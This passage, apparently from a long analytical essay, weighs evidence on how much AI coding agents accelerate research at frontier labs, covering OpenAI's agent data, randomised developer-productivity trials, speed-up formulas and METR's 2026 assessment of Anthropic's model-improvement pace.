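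Newer data weaken that conclusion. According to the November post, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Most of the improvement may have come after July. Agents may also have increasingly finished alone the kinds of tasks they had previously finished with help, which would raise the unaided rate without changing the overall completion rate. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam's "flat" may fairly describe the months up to July, but it no longer describes 2026 as a whole.

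OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate as the agents improved, which could distort any such trend. The agents would look worse than they are if researchers gave them harder tasks, and better if researchers delegated only what agents do well.

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote in the September data. iXBT reports that when OpenAI asked its specialists who had come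 up with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, they mostly credited people. But some of the pretraining specialists had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones.

None of this has yet dramatically changed the pace of progress in OpenAI's models. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the whole frontier since late 2024. The two series cover different periods and perhaps different models, so the small difference means little. Most of the growth in agent use also came after June 2026, too late to affect many of the models in the comparison. But progress clearly did not speed up by anything close to the elevenfold growth in agent work over the same period.

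### Did some labs start earlier than others?

If the labs adopted agents at different times, the early adopters should have pulled ahead first. Anthropic has the earliest clear date, 2025, when Claude Code launched and the amount of code its engineers merged began to climb. In a chart Willison describes, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents stays near zero through February 2026, reaches about $150 a day in June and climbs to about $600 in late August. Taken at face value, these dates put Anthropic's adoption about a year ahead of OpenAI's.

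Anthropic's series covers engineers' code, while OpenAI's chart follows the median member of its research organisation. Enthusiasts at OpenAI may have used agents heavily long before the median researcher did. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used them more than ten times as much as the median researcher.

The evidence for when coding agents began to affect Google's research is anecdotal. A FutureSearch writer who used to make forecasts at Google ranked it third of five companies for automating research, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and had heard that its staff hardly used agentic coding. Google had by then reported that AI generated half of its new code. Both can be true if much of that code came from tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The rise in AI's share of Google's new code from 25 to 75 per cent therefore doesn't show when agents began to affect its research.

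Anthropic's lead of a year also shrinks if measured from when AI took on substantial pieces of research. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, and OpenAI's median researcher was barely using agents. AI use at both companies changed quickly over the following spring and summer. Anthropic's clear head start was therefore in 2025, when agents were weaker, needed more supervision and probably saved less time.

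That is enough for a rough comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI, though it is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. If even the agents of 2025 gave their users a large advantage, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI by the middle of 2026, which we can check using capability scores. A gain could have other causes, though. FutureSearch also credited Anthropic with an edge in coding models and the strongest staff, and either could have helped it even if AI did not speed up its research. If Anthropic did not gain, that would be evidence against a large early effect, but only weak evidence about the effect of the agents of late 2026, which both labs adopted at nearly the same time.

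### What better reporting would contain

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that existing data leave the extent of automation uncertain, because benchmarks mostly test software engineering rather than tasks such as choosing between research ideas, and even a good result may not carry over to a working lab. It says the data also reveal little about the consequences of automation, such as how often human reviewers miss errors that AI introduces. The paper proposes a set of metrics for companies to track, because no single metric is reliable but several together can make up for each other's weaknesses.

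Some of these metrics would be fairly easy to collect. A lab could report how many researchers it employs, how it divides its compute, and what share of its research spending goes on capital such as chips rather than people. If AI were replacing research labour, the capital share should rise and a lab should need fewer researchers for the same work. The capital share would also rise if a lab simply bought more chips, which is one reason to read the metrics together.

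Records of how researchers spend their time would take more effort, but would directly address the weakness of code shares. In the example of the ten-day experiment, they would show coding time falling from 2.5 days to a quarter of a day, checking taking another quarter of a day, and no change in the time spent on everything else. Randomised comparisons of human and AI work would be even better evidence, but according to the paper they would probably take considerably more work than staff surveys.

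Comparing labs also requires common definitions. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to having them than their headline figures suggest, because both already draw on Epoch AI's work. Anthropic uses Epoch's automation levels, and OpenAI uses Epoch's list of research activities to sort what agents do into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. If both labs reported automation levels for each phase every quarter, outsiders could see whether one had, for example, handed experiment design to AI six months before the other.

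Commercial secrecy limits what labs disclose, as the redactions in METR's assessment show. The paper suggests that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would show how far automation has gone in the field as a whole, but they couldn't be used to test lead amplification because they would hide the differences between labs.

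## Trials of developer productivity

The labs' records show how much work AI does, but not how long people would have needed without it. A randomised trial can measure the difference in working time. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people do with AI and which without, so a large difference probably comes from the tools and not from easier tasks or better programmers.

Google, which owns a frontier lab, ran such a trial on 96 of its software engineers in the summer of 2024. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that three AI features cut the time spent on one complex task by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. A year later METR got the opposite result with newer models.

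### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were already listed, developers could not make AI look useful by writing longer code or splitting one task into two.

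The developers completed 246 tasks, at an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate after the trial | 20% less |
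| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so a real slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects, including their unwritten conventions, so well that the AI had little to add.

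The developers could choose not to use AI even when random assignment allowed it. If they had known when it would save time, they would have used it only then and lost no time. Overconfidence in the tools therefore partly explains the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to all programming, and think that people who start small projects or work on unfamiliar code could gain a lot. A frontier lab presumably has both kinds of work, since its engineers know its large training systems well and its researchers write short new programs to try ideas. The tools have also improved a great deal since early 2025. But the 39-point error in the developers' own estimates is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside the labs consists of such estimates.

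### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' completion time by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish a speed-up.

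METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

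Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and makes the other two four times as fast, so the total falls from 20 hours to 17, or by 15 per cent. If the developer submits only the eight tasks that AI doesn't speed up, METR measures no effect.

The missing people and tasks were those that developers expected AI to help most, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), partly supports this. It finds a 6 per cent speed-up across the whole sample and a 12 per cent speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They may have expected even larger savings on the tasks they withheld. But high expectations are weak evidence of a large speed-up, since developers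 in the first trial also had high expectations.

Agents also made working time harder to measure. Developers often switched to another task while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the first one had taken. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this mostly on conversations with them.

### Much more code, slightly more software

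Researchers can avoid the refusals by comparing people's output in their ordinary work before and after they start using AI. This gives far larger samples, but people choose when to start and how much to use AI, and eager adopters may differ from everyone else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

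He and colleagues credit AI with less than half of this increase. They compared each developer's output with the same person's output before AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 per cent. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target simply by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

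Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent as the company turned to automated review. The rate at which developers later reversed their changes stayed flat, so quality did not collapse, though slower kinds of damage could have gone unnoticed. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. Because the company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

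A similar bottleneck appears in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a much broader study of 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, agents increased lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, but the average time from submission to merging rose by 49 per cent. The rate at which firms completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

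Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same loss between stages of production among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI in private. Among developers who had taken up all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the number of lines changed rose 17-fold. These developers made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes, worked on 50 per cent more projects, and published 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that other people can use.

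People tend to adopt a coding tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, so their output could rise even if the tool has no effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Commits rose by 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool, far less than after they adopted AI agents. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers but by 62 per cent among the most active. If staff at frontier labs resemble the most active developers, the average increase is too high an estimate for them.

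On GitHub, lines of code increased by even more than Anthropic's eightfold rise, but releases increased by only 30 per cent. Releases are an imperfect measure of research results, though, and a lab can use an internal tool without publishing it.

### Speed and value in people's own estimates

People's own estimates are usually much higher than these measurements, partly because speed and value differ. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer keeps the same split, daily output rises from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests.

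The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33 times. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a speed-up of 1.5 times. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra four pull requests are worth something but probably less than the first four. When AI makes one kind of work much faster, the two figures differ widely, because people start doing things they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Its own staff, for example, have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

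Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, other researchers and company founders, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for value were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The wording that gave 2 times for March 2026 was also used to ask about other years, and respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

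Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their own productivity in 2025. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

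The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview has the same weakness. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is the measure that gives the highest number. If the staff also overestimated by the same proportion as the 16 developers of 2025, the actual gain would be about 2.7-fold. This figure is only illustrative, because Anthropic's staff had far better tools and much more practice than those developers.

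Redwood Research objects that Anthropic never made clear what had become four times as large. If AI were as valuable as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings, Redwood would expect fully automated AI research much sooner than it does. It guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was as valuable as a speed-up of about 1.55 times for all staff work and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It still wants the labs to run more surveys with clearer questions, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about unreleased models. By October 2026, Anthropic's informal Slack polls were producing estimates as high as 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR treated them as very weak evidence.

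### From a faster task to a faster lab

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours of work, of which coding takes 40. If coding becomes three times as fast, it takes 13.3 hours, and the other work still takes 60. The cycle now lasts 73.3 hours, so it is 1.36 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again. With s for coding's share of the original time and g for how many times faster it becomes:

speed of the whole cycle = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

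| Coding's share of the cycle | Coding 2 times as fast | 3 times | 10 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The share of the research cycle spent on coding matters as much as how much agents speed up coding. A lab that spends 60 per cent of its cycle on coding gains more from agents that triple coding speed than a lab that spends 40 per cent would gain from a tenfold increase. The gains measured in real work are well below threefold. If coding takes 40 per cent of the cycle, METR's 18 per cent time saving would make the whole cycle 1.08 times as fast, and the 1.46-fold gain in pull requests would make it 1.14 times as fast.

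This rule applies to a fixed list of work, like the engineer's old day. Researchers can do better by changing the list. When coding is cheap, they can run three variants of an experiment where they would once have run one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with him, uses a standard formula from economics for this case:

gain in research output = (increase in code)^(coding's share of the time)

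If coding keeps its 40 per cent share and researchers produce three times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 3^0.4, or about 1.55. The gain in this example is therefore a factor of 1.36 for the old list of work and 1.55 for value. A survey question about how long the new list would have taken without AI would give 1.8.

Kwa applies the formula to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, he gets a multiplier of 8^0.5, or 2.83. But part of the increase is probably just longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code lowers Kwa's figure to about 2. His overall guess is about 2.5, compared with Redwood's 1.55 and the staff's own estimate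 of 4.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without more of the other work. Kwa's simple formula corresponds to a value of 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it in ordinary software. If the same value held between coding and the rest of research at Anthropic, Kwa's fuller model would imply that staff now write code more than 250 times as fast as before. That is hard to believe, so either bottlenecks constrain AI research less than ordinary software, or much of Anthropic's new code contributes little to research.

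Waiting for computation reduces all these speedups. Suppose the researcher must also wait 50 hours for chips to finish a training run. AI assistance then shortens the cycle from 150 hours to 123.3, making it 1.22 times as fast instead of 1.36. The researcher can start a second experiment during the wait, but if the lab's chips are already busy, it joins a queue.

To estimate the effect on a whole lab, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same number of chips, making staff 1.36 times as productive would make the lab's research 1.19 times as fast, and Kwa's figure of 2.83 would make it 1.77 times as fast. Staff would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the lab's pace. This explains how Kwa can believe researchers have gained a lot even though Anthropic said in April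 2026 that AI had come nowhere near doubling its overall progress.

By the same formula, differences in computing power can easily matter more than differences in AI tools. If one lab triples its computing power in a year while its rival doubles its own, the first lab gains a 1.2-fold advantage in research speed, even if its AI agents are no better. AI can also sometimes rewrite a training program so that it needs less computing time. METR chose a task of this kind for its latest trial.

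### Newer AI against older AI

Lead amplification depends on what a lab gains from having better AI than its rival, whereas nearly all of these studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. Two of the field studies offer some indirect evidence on the effect of better models, but their results conflict. He and colleagues found that a developer's gain kept growing with use, from about 12 per cent at adoption, but couldn't link the growth to new models. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as that of the real releases. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. These users' gain declined and levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best models available, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. Demirer and colleagues attribute the sharp rise to the better model, because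 steady learning would have produced a steadier one.

If the gain comes from practice, a lab that started a year early keeps an advantage that its rivals can't buy, but if it comes from the model, the advantage lasts only until the rivals have a model as good.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly tested the effect of a better model and had no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

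The two models are four months apart, which is about the lag between the imaginary labs in the earlier examples. Suppose the follower's agents make coding 3 times as fast, and the leader's make it 5.4 times as fast, which is 1.8 times the follower's speed. If coding took 40 per cent of the cycle before AI, the leader's staff get through a cycle 9 per cent faster than the follower's. If both labs have equal chips, Greenblatt's formula reduces that advantage to about 5 per cent for the lab as a whole. For a lab that gains around 15 points a year on the ECI, a 5 per cent advantage adds less than one point a year, far too little to see in the scores.

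If the leader's staff were 1.8 times as fast at everything, including choosing experiments, the lab would be 38 per cent faster and gain almost 6 extra points a year. METR's task has a fixed goal and a measurable score, so it isn't evidence of such a broad advantage. In either case, the lag would stay at four months, as in the earlier example, unless the leader also used its AI better.

No trial has compared two labs, and few participants worked at an AI lab. The closest were 96 people at Google, but they were software engineers using 2024 tools. Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic have many more chips and internal models that outsiders can't use, so they may gain more than the trial participants, though they may also lose more time waiting for chips. A lab could measure the effect of a better model by giving half of its researchers the newest internal model and the other half the previous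 one for a month, then comparing how many useful results each group produced, but this would slow down part of its own research.

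## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, which matters more in a race between labs than how quickly people finish tasks, which the productivity trials had measured. On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Lead amplification requires AI to speed up the leading lab's research noticeably, and METR's finding is the most direct outside evidence that it has done so at any lab.

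### What METR could see

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of algorithmic progress, headcounts, code volumes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

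METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR also said that the staff survey behind that conclusion had problems with sample size and wording, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it.

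### From test scores to a speed

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models that Anthropic has not released. METR could place such a model on the timeline by the day on which most Anthropic employees could first use it. The newest of them have the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

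METR then compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, meaning that Anthropic's models gained as much in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage of the assessment in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which a reader tries to redraw METR's graph in several ways, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15.

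| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, which also draws on evidence other than benchmarks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise) |

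The last row gives the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the project, though some disagreed. It applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

### Doubts that the interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and from the method of converting test results into points. The conversion method matters more as models approach the top of a benchmark.

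If a lab's models improve from 50 to 55 per cent on a benchmark in one year and from 90 to 95 per cent in a later one, the later improvement counts for more, because only the hardest tasks are left. How much more depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), the later improvement counts for 2.9 times as much. With a logistic distribution, which looks similar but has more tasks at the extremes, it counts for 3.7 times as much. The same test results would therefore show a different acceleration under each distribution.

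The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumption about difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this problem will probably get worse. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that such capabilities are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post on public models.

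The estimate of 1.4 is probably a second estimate for Anthropic, not a growth rate for its rivals. METR got it by including other developers' models, but both of its explanations for the drop are about how the index scores Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low in the main analysis, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison is unfair to its models.

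#### A jump or a faster pace

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models kept climbing steeply after Claude Mythos, which makes it hard to believe that scores jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace. thezvi concedes that one could argue for this single jump from the public models alone. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

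A lab that usually gains 15 points a year could gain 29 in one year either by making a single 14-point jump or by nearly doubling its speed. The following year, it would gain 15 points after a jump, but 29 if the higher speed lasted. A jump would widen Anthropic's lead once, and rivals could close the gap by making the same improvement, whereas a lasting increase in speed would widen the lead every year until rivals sped up too.

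#### A slow start

The size of the acceleration also depends on the earlier pace. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points would be a 1.45-fold acceleration.

Reasoning models are one possible reason. The faster trend they brought appears in METR's time horizons and a mathematics index as well as in the ECI, according to Epoch AI. METR's earlier period starts in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models appeared, so it includes some of the slower progress before them. But reasoning models were in wide use well before October 2025, so they explain the earlier period's low average better than an acceleration that began in that month.

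#### Tasks that are easy to check

An index made of benchmarks leaves out most work that is hard to grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark developers choose clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them, so the results overstate what AI can do in messy real work. He finds that the length of tasks that agents reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so his argument does not directly contradict METR's measurement.

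Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at checkable tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing experiments. METR thinks it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason, but it also found signs that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### How Anthropic's own estimates rose

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI came nowhere near doubling its overall progress. By August its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and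 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, sets thresholds for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

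In September, Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling attributable to AI in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Anthropic then reported 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR added data from newer unreleased models, as Infobae explains. METR used more models to measure the same period, so the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't mean that Anthropic sped up further between the two documents.

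Another difference is that the 1.9 is an acceleration from all causes, while the Opus card's cautious wording was about AI's contribution. If 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, as METR guesses, AI by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. So METR's figures can be right even if AI has not yet doubled Anthropic's pace.

### How METR divided the credit

METR first considered the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, and is confident that it did not cause the acceleration. If a lab triples its training compute every year, the extra chips contribute to progress every year, but they don't make progress faster than the year before unless compute starts growing faster, say by quadrupling each year. METR found no such change in Anthropic's compute figures. Chips could still explain much of Anthropic's lead over a lab that has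 fewer of them.

The faster slope starts in October 2025, but Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development as late as February 2026. METR therefore thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share of the speed-up grew afterwards. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. AI still helps when people direct the work, however. Another researcher said that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

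METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026 is a subjective judgement based on the compute data, the interviews, the surveys and evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. The public material does not include a calculation that derives the 80 per cent from these inputs, and a reader who gave more weight to hiring could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

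Greenblatt's rough formula can be used to check whether METR's estimate is plausible. If Anthropic's overall pace doubled and 80 per cent of the increase comes from AI, AI made the lab about 1.8 times as fast. With the same chips, that would require staff to be about 2.9 times as productive. Kwa had guessed about 2.5 from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers were merging in the second quarter, before the newest internal models existed. METR's estimate is therefore at or slightly above the high end of what the code suggests. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

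The staff's own estimates fit much less well. In October's Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, staff reported an average twelvefold gain from Anthropic's most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. By the same formula, that gain would make the lab 3.9 times as fast, well above the 3 that METR considers high but unsurprising. Either the staff overestimated, as people in the productivity trials did, or they meant a gain on selected tasks rather than all their work.

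### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

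The redactions mainly make it harder to check whether AI caused the gains. Outsiders can redraw the AECI graph and argue about the slope, as dprkay did, but they don't have the data on algorithmic progress or the stages of training. The first could show directly whether Anthropic was finding improvements faster, and the second could show whether the gains came where researchers used AI most. METR itself says that, without this data, the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal.

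thezvi believes METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The hidden material could make the published conclusion more convincing without making it much more certain. METR has an interest of its own here, which it discloses, since criticising redactions could cost it future access to AI companies.

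Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would provide its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its scaling policy.

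His defence has some bearing on lead amplification, because a roadmap would help only labs that don't already know the methods. Anthropic apparently thinks that at least some of what drives its speed-up has not yet reached its rivals. If it's right, the advantage could last as long as those methods stay secret. But Anthropic can't easily know what its rivals have discovered, and a company would probably protect such details even if its closest competitors had found the same methods.

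### Twice as fast, but not necessarily self-sustaining

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. METR's finding two months later is consistent with that judgment, because a lab can double its speed even if its feedback loop weakens over time.

Burtsev's ratio is the size of each gain in research speed relative to the gain that led to it. Suppose better tools and new staff make a lab's research 50 per cent faster, and the ratio is 0.5, so each gain leads to another half as large in the next development cycle. The lab then adds 25 percentage points, then 12.5, and so on. The total gain approaches 100 per cent, so the lab levels off at twice its original speed. With a ratio of 1.1, each gain would be larger than the last, and the lab would keep accelerating.

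Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the pace is still rising. METR's main comparison can't show this because it measures one average slope before October 2025 and one after. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it lists them among the reasons its estimate could be too low. It also found no limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

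How Anthropic uses AI also supports the more cautious view for now. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". People's time therefore remains a bottleneck.

### One lab and no comparison

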